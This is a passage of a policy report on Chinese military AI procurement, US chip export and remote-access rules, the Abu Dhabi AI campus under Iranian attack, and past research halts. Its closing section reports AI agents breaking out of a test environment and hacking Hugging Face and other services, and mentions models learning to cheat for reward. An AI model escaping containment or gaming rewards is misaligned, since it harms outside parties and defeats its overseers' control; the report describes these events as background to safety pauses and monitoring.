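McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract details, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. They sorted the 338 that had won two or more into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

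| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state arms maker, won 90.

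The study leaves out secret contracts, so it almost certainly underestimates how much AI the PLA buys. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. The ownership data is also weak because it relies on what companies report about themselves. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, used to be a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

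The definition of "AI-related" is also broad enough to include virtual reality platforms, logistics systems and drones. One drone maker won 12 contracts, most of them for drones and related equipment. The count is therefore a better measure of the variety of the PLA's suppliers than of how advanced their AI is.

The contracts with published prices total $535.5 million over two years. At the New Carlisle data centre's cost per megawatt, that would buy about 14 megawatts, so the known purchases could not have paid for frontier development even if the PLA had spent all the money on it, which it did not. The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe make products such as drones, combat simulators and translation systems. Their study describes no contract with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of China's main developers of general-purpose models.

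The PLA's requests for proposals suggest similar priorities. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands from the same two years and found requests for systems that support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. A supplier could build many of these systems on a model someone else had trained.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 contract notices from April to November 2020 and found that fusion was already helping the PLA get commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad. American export controls may not have done much to change this. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked bodies acquired after the United States tightened its controls in 2022. Like CSET's report, it relied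 on procurement records, which would not show secret purchases or planned purchases that failed.

### DeepSeek and the American lists

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of major models, so the PLA can download them, adapt them to its own data and run them on its own networks. It would not need the developers' permission, and they might never find out. Military use of such a model is therefore poor evidence that the military funded it, or even that the developer cooperated.

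In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. That year a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the list and would probably not get one. But the Trump administration had not listed DeepSeek by June 2026, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

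DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now* reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. The quoted remarks do not address any work DeepSeek may have done for the military. Beijing objected again in October, when the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything other companies had developed with them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

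The word "supported" could mean that DeepSeek's engineers work on military systems, that the company passes data to intelligence agencies, or only that it helps military users run a model anyone can download. It is unclear from the official's published remarks which was meant. The PLA need not have paid for DeepSeek's research in any of these cases.

In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, alleging that it developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy, which describes itself as a private non-profit institution, said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The public cannot check the US claim, but if it is right, the academy has done frontier-style research with a military aim.

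The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which may not do business with the US military. In June 2026 it added about two dozen, including Alibaba and the search company Baidu. Tencent, another large AI developer, had been on the list since 2025. A listing can damage a company's reputation but often has little effect on its ordinary sales, as Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* notes.

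A listing is also weak evidence that the PLA pays for a company's AI. Business Today's *US escalates pressure on China* explains that nearly any Chinese company operating in the United States could qualify for listing because of military–civil fusion. John McEntee, a former White House official who now lobbies for Tencent, said that by the same logic Ford and GM would be American military companies. Tencent pays him to argue this, but his point about the breadth of the test is reasonable.

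Commercial considerations also affect the list. In February, the Pentagon published a version without two Chinese memory-chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes. Some officials had worried that the omission would help the two companies against competitors such as Micron, an American firm. The June version included both companies again.

### Where China's computers are

*China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced across all of China's regions by mid-2024. The central government directs the expansion, but companies own some of the largest sites, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

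Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. An H100 chip provides roughly a thousandth of an exaflop, so the total is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. This is about half of what Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 alone in November 2026. The official figure may leave out some chips and include others that are useless for training. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still described the total as an open question. If the official figure is roughly right, China has spread a modest amount of computing over a very large number of sites, few of which could hold a frontier training run.

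The best-known military connections involve supercomputers. The US government says the Chinese manufacturer Sugon builds machines that serve defence modernisation. Such computers can simulate aircraft, rockets and nuclear weapons, much as Venado does at Los Alamos. In March 2025 the United States blacklisted several of Sugon's suppliers, along with six subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. It alleged that Inspur had illegally obtained American hardware for customers, some with ties to the PLA, as Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports.

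Nobody seems to have publicly identified a secret Chinese site that trains frontier models. One could exist, and outsiders might not be able to find it. But chips are scarce in China, and a hidden cluster large enough for frontier training would have to take a noticeable share of them from companies that are already looking abroad for more.

### Training abroad

The United States requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, confirmed this in guidance in May (BIS 2026). Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in someone else's data centre.

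Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their newest language models outside China to use Nvidia chips, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint from the *Financial Times*. The practice grew after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had bought a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained in China instead. Huawei stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help develop Chinese AI chips.

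DeepSeek's position may have changed since. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow exports of these chips to China, so if DePue is right, DeepSeek has either used smuggled chips or started to rent chips abroad as well.

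Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for domestic clients in China. The rules for military secrets are presumably stricter. A company could train a general model in Malaysia, but would therefore have to bring the weights back to China before anyone fine-tuned it for the PLA.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

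Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is the best-documented case. In July 2026 a White House official said the company had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Bloomberg later obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

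The Chinese government has made the chip shortage worse. When President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing blocked the imports to protect Chinese chip makers. Moonshot then looked to Europe, where it discussed leasing 8,000 or more chips to run its models and asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The government's decision to put industrial policy ahead of the needs of its leading AI developers suggests that it has considerable power over them but does not always prioritize frontier AI.

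### The American rule of November 2026

The US government had reasons to leave remote access unrestricted for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that doing so let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept those companies as customers of American firms, and left the government able to threaten restrictions later.

The Commerce Department carried out that threat on November 19, 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence before using advanced American chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or one two-thousandth of Colossus 2.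 The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Some operators with Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

The rule has weaknesses. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it the authority it now claims, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre company might challenge the rule on that basis. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the rule, told Hindustan Times in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that everything would depend on enforcement.

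Even so, Chinese developers seem to expect serious delays. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. The developer Zhipu had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November, and a source said the rule could push it into 2027. Both estimates come from unnamed sources in Lin (2026), *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, and a company might exaggerate the harm to get the rule softened.

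In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether such systems can handle long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones at first, but he expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

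When a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, it pays for the run, but a non-Chinese company usually owns the site, and the United States can now try to stop the work by refusing a licence. The PLA has no obvious role. If the company moves the work to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, most of the power to stop it passes from Washington to Beijing. The licensing rule may slow Chinese developers for a year or two and then leave more of their training in places where no foreign government can interrupt it.

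### Is every Chinese laboratory a military asset?

People who answer yes mainly worry about what the Chinese state could demand. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the *Wall Street Journal* that Washington still considers China's commercial technology champions "integral to Beijing's military modernization". On this view, it hardly matters that Alibaba trains its models with its own money, because the company could not expect to beat the government in court if the PLA needed the best model or the engineers who built it. The contract notices partly support this view, because they include universities with little known connection to the military. East China Normal University, for example, won five AI contracts, although an Australian tracker of Chinese defence research rated it "low risk".

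Sceptics can point out that the policy works unevenly in practice. McFaul and colleagues found that private firms still face high barriers, and that the state protects its arms makers from competition, especially for major weapons. Twenty-five organisations won 23 percent of all the contracts. China's best developers also rent foreign chips that the United States could cut off, and a government that had fully merged its civilian and military research would probably not leave them dependent on those chips.

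Both views can be right, because one concerns what the state could take in a crisis and the other concerns who funds and directs the work now. The available evidence favours the sceptics on the second point. It also suggests that the PLA could not stop frontier development by withdrawing its money, whereas ARPA could have done so in the 1960s. The civilian government probably could stop it by ordering companies to stop training or by cutting off their supply of chips.

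American policy has to account for both possibilities, and restricting everyone is the easiest response. McFaul thinks the wide range of suppliers limits how far the United States can hold back China's military by targeting particular organisations. His co-author Bresnick sees momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Their study warns that blanket restrictions could disrupt useful research and isolate American scientists. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua, after a congressional report criticised such ties in September 2024.

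## Moving frontier computing to the Gulf

Chinese developers have trained models abroad because they could not legally import the best chips. American developers can buy those chips at home, but they also need land, electricity and investors, which the Gulf states offer. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a site in Abu Dhabi that would hold the largest group of AI data centres outside America. The project is probably the best test so far of whether frontier development can move to another country. By late 2026 the plan was still in place after a war, but nobody had reported training a frontier model there.

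### The Abu Dhabi campus

The full UAE-US AI Campus would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about four times as much as Colossus 2. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs about $30 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in The Straits Times. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

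In late October 2026, G42's data centre division still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE before the end of the year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Earlier that month, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* had described this part as almost finished, so Stargate UAE was probably not yet running models for customers. It was expected to open with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to DealStreetAsia's *'Stargate UAE' AI data centre to come online in 2026*. If these are Blackwells, it would start with roughly 15 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

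The published plans are mostly about inference. UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says American cloud companies would use the campus to offer the region "latency-friendly" services, which respond quickly because the computers are nearby. A short delay matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's reply but hardly at all to a training run. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. One customer may be the state oil company ADNOC, which agreed in November to use OpenAI's software to plan production and sales, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

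None of this rules out training. A full gigawatt on one site would be large enough for it, and OpenAI could use the same chips for both purposes.

### The terms of the bargain

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's American data centres. In return, it got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology after more than a year. Reuters journalist Maccioni reported in autumn 2025 that the deal was not yet final because of American concerns about the UAE's links to China.

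That November, Washington let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* had cited reports of a pending deal for as many as 500,000 chips. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Little is publicly known about these requirements.

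In July 2026, the Commerce Department set out more general terms, which depend on the buyer, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced American chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
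| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed, but the department intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless the department approves the company |

Anthropic is not among the approved companies, so it would need a licence or a separate approval to install its own chips there.

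The rule also controls where the chips go after delivery. The recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, so G42 could not pass chips to an unapproved Emirati company without a licence. Mondaq notes that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence in the UAE, as it does elsewhere. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for smuggling. An officer can count the chips in a hall but cannot easily see who is using them over a network, so the United States presumably depends on the site operators' records for that.

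G42 and Core42 lose their special treatment in April 2027 unless they have become American companies or received a new approval. The commerce secretary would decide on a new approval after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not define what the companies must do to become American. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM for its article *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the present arrangement than to restructure the companies.

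The Pentagon has no formal role in that decision, but military ties helped the UAE get its status. The rule cites the country's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner and its help in the war with Iran.

The limits on Chinese ties apply more to particular companies than to the UAE as a whole. According to Park, G42 gave up its holdings in the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, but two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China.

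The Gulf also invests in the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the UAE's ambassador described investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories as part of the partnership. Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These investments give Washington some leverage, since the UAE would have a lot to lose if it broke the agreement. They give Abu Dhabi less control than one might expect from their size. For example, MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, but no Gulf investor owns as much as 5 percent of the company.

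An Abu Dhabi firm bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Before the midterm elections, they promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects cooperation to survive a change in Congress because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other.

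### Saudi Arabia's weaker position

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. In November 2025, Humain received approval for 35,000 chips, the same number as G42, on the day it announced plans to buy 600,000, according to the US broadcaster KFGO. It also plans data centres with xAI, including one of 500 megawatts.

Since then the UAE has moved ahead. The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, which still relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. Park thinks the UAE's closer defence ties and better-documented compliance help explain its lead. She does not think links to China clearly separate the two countries, though Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

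Saudi data centres are also more scattered, and American cloud companies dominate the market, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region to customers in November 2026, and Amazon expects to offer up to 50 megawatts in the country's first AI zone by 2028. Such projects are mainly useful for serving nearby customers.

### The attacks on Amazon

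The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* called the strikes the first disruption of this kind.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were there to keep out intruders and were no use against drones.

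Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. Customers can keep a backup in another zone. But according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attacks disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which caused many backup plans to fail. In April, a second site in Bahrain was damaged.

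At the end of April, 31 Amazon services in the two countries were still disrupted, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Amazon had waived March usage charges, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to a report reposted on chat.macaw.me. In September the company said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) adds in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline.

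Much of the work moved quickly, though, and Amazon says many of its customers in Bahrain now run their software from other parts of the world. A developer with model weights in Abu Dhabi could presumably do the same if it kept a copy elsewhere. After a strike, it would need replacement chips far more than the lost files.

Iran justified the Bahrain attack by claiming that the site supported American military and intelligence work, which outsiders cannot easily check. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military does use Amazon's cloud, including for the unclassified version of Claude, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. A data centre can evidently become a target because of what one customer may be doing there, and the other customers lose service too.

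Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In March its Revolutionary Guards listed G42 among 18 possible corporate targets. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been a target. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

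### How the plans changed

By September, Emirati officials were reconsidering the design of the campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data. They were also adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. Stargate UAE would continue at its original site with some extra protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

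Spreading out the later phases would make them harder to destroy but less useful for large training runs, which are easier to do on one site. Inference would be affected much less, because each data centre can serve its own users. If the UAE adopts the new design, the war will have pushed the project further towards inference.

Companies have mostly kept to their existing plans. Work continued on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects, despite higher insurance costs and delays from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In September Microsoft announced it would invest more than $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, of which only $2 billion was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about investing further. One commentator warned in The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under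 the cloud of war* that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

Gulf governments are also thinking about moving some of their own computing abroad. In a "digital embassy", a state keeps servers in another country under its own laws. Estonia has stored copies of government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the premises without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla thinks it would be difficult to ask a host country to accept sensitive work it cannot inspect. A foreign AI developer that wanted to keep its weights secret in Abu Dhabi would be asking for much the same thing.

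### Whether money and cheap power are enough

Obstacles in the United States could lead AI developers to build in the Gulf instead. Local opposition has delayed or cancelled many American data centres, and a large site needs a huge amount of electricity. Gulf governments have land, energy and sovereign funds that can invest billions. Soliman expects these advantages and open-source models to give the region a growing autonomy "that no single external power can fully gatekeep". If he is right, a country that restricts AI development might only move it to the Gulf.

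Cheap electricity gives the Gulf only a small cost advantage. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $530 million. The $30 billion for Stargate UAE, spread over five years, comes to $6 billion a year. Even free electricity would save only about 8 percent of the combined cost. *The Washington Post* reports that protective walls and similar measures could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre. If that applied to the full $30 billion, it would cancel more than half of the saving from free electricity.

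Getting enough electricity may matter more than its price. But the UAE too will have to build a lot to supply it, since the full campus would use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The chips are a much greater constraint. Nearly all of them come from Nvidia, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. If Washington stopped deliveries, the UAE could keep using the chips it already has, but they would be outdated within a few years. It could turn to Huawei, but that would break the agreement that gave it access to better chips.

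Staffing is less of an obstacle for inference, since a data centre needs few people and the developer's researchers can stay in California. An independent Emirati frontier developer would need its own researchers. Abu Dhabi has produced language models, including Jais and K2 Think, but independent researchers told DW (2026) that Jais performed surprisingly badly and that claims about K2 Think were exaggerated. These opinions cover only two models and don't measure all the talent in the country, but they give little sign that the knowledge needed for frontier work has moved there with the chips.

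The need to protect model weights gives a developer another reason to keep its most valuable work at home. Marks notes that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computers, but the UAE's national security adviser controls the company building the site. RAND's highest security level requires a developer to keep out the most capable states, which is especially difficult if a state controls the building and the power supply. Inference carries some of this risk because it requires a copy of the weights on site. Training would also expose unreleased models and possibly the methods behind them.

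The UAE's alliance with the United States helped it get the chips and should help defend them, but Iran attacks Gulf sites largely because of that alliance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who criticised these projects before the war, calls data centres "soft targets" and thinks building them in the Gulf makes the United States too dependent on other countries. Soliman replies that Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack. That is a good argument that construction can continue, but a developer planning a months-long training run can usually choose somewhere safer.

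### What moved and who could stop it

Chips, buildings and a great deal of money have moved to the Gulf. Copies of finished models will follow when Stargate UAE opens. The American developers have kept their researchers, most of their know-how and, as far as the public knows, all their frontier training elsewhere.

The UAE could stop the work on its territory most directly, by cutting the power or closing the site, but this would damage an industry it has spent years trying to attract. Iran could destroy computing capacity but could not stop developers from moving the work to another country.

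The United States has the widest power to stop frontier development in the Gulf, even though it does not own the site. It can end approvals for new chips and give orders to the American companies that run the computers. It would have more trouble stopping G42 from using chips already in the country. It now claims authority over remote access to installed chips when the customer is Chinese. It might try to extend that authority to other customers, but the legal basis is uncertain.

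How easily a developer could escape an American restriction by moving to the Gulf would depend on what was restricted. A moratorium on new data centres in the United States would leave companies free to build in Abu Dhabi, but a law against training more capable models could cover American companies wherever their computers were. A developer could try to avoid such a law by becoming an Emirati company, but it would then lose the approval it had as an American company and need the US government's permission to get more chips.

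## Three halts: Soviet biological weapons, virus experiments and the AI pauses of 2026

Governments and companies have tried to halt dangerous research before. States gave up biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly went on to build a much larger programme. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI training.

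### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection body. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The ban also depends on purpose, because countries may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful uses such as making vaccines.

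The Soviet armed forces already had biological weapons laboratories when their government signed the treaty. Around 1974 the government added Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some of these products, which made its cover more believable, but military officers held many of its senior posts and the defence ministry was its main customer.

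Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who later called himself Ken Alibek, said that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000. He had also run a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan designed to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came. Historians have questioned some of Alibek's other claims, but they do not dispute that the programme existed or that it was enormous.

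Western governments were suspicious early on. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outside researchers could not establish the true source until they worked in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Biopreparat stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but the experts still saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including a test chamber apparently built to withstand explosions.

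Alibek joined a return visit to the United States that December. He had believed that the Americans were also secretly making biological weapons, but he found no sign of it at the sites he toured, which included Dugway and Pine Bluff, two of the bases where the Army now wants data centres. He defected in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme existed and ordered an end to it. But Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government has continued to accuse Russia of having an offensive programme.

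The treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme partly because the Soviet Union risked little by cheating. Foreigners had no right to enter the buildings, and much of the equipment could also make medicines. Soviet scientists also had a reason to carry on because they believed the Americans were cheating, a belief that inspections on both sides might have corrected. But inspectors might not have found everything. The visitors of 1991 knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them.

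An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with purpose, since the same chips can train a frontier model, run a chatbot or simulate the weather. One advantage is that a gigawatt data centre is much harder to hide than a fermentation plant. But the military temptation is probably greater. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, whereas the Pentagon does not take that view of AI.

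### The pause on virus experiments

In 2011 two research groups revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such experiments could help predict a pandemic, while critics feared they could start one. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax.

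That October, the White House paused new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or easier for mammals to catch through the air. The government asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop voluntarily, but it did not ban the experiments.

The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. An agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let ten projects continue. Several of the ten were on MERS, where testing vaccines and drugs required laboratory animals that could catch the disease. The other 11 projects, eight on influenza and three on MERS, were still paused when NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a system for reviewing such proposals.

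Some related work continued abroad with American money. In 2014, before the pause, NIH had given a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that passed part of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered these experiments. It accepted EcoHealth's argument that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew much faster than the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly when one of the combined viruses made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth disputed this.

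The Wuhan experiments continued during the pause, with NIH's permission. People still dispute whether the pause should have covered them, and the answer depends largely on how one reads the definition of covered research. Nobody has established that American scientists moved a paused project to China to avoid the restriction. Laboratories with foreign or private funding were free to ignore the pause, but there is no complete count of how many did similar work.

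The origin of Covid-19 is a separate question and remains unresolved. In 2023 four US intelligence agencies leaned towards natural infection from an animal, while the FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory accident, with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it needed. NIH says the viruses in the experiments it funded were too different to have become the pandemic virus, but this does not settle what else the institute may have been studying.

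The pause worked on the 11 projects because NIH paid for them and their laboratories had few other sources of money. A similar pause might have stopped most American AI research in 1965, but it would hardly affect privately funded frontier training now.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's first pause came after its own AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece.

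OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models for two weeks. In this training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it may learn to cheat if cheating also earns the reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned one stayed on hold. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better and expand its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

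Another reason for caution was Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. Those rules required it to slow down until it had stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay the release, so the decision was OpenAI's own. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, though its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

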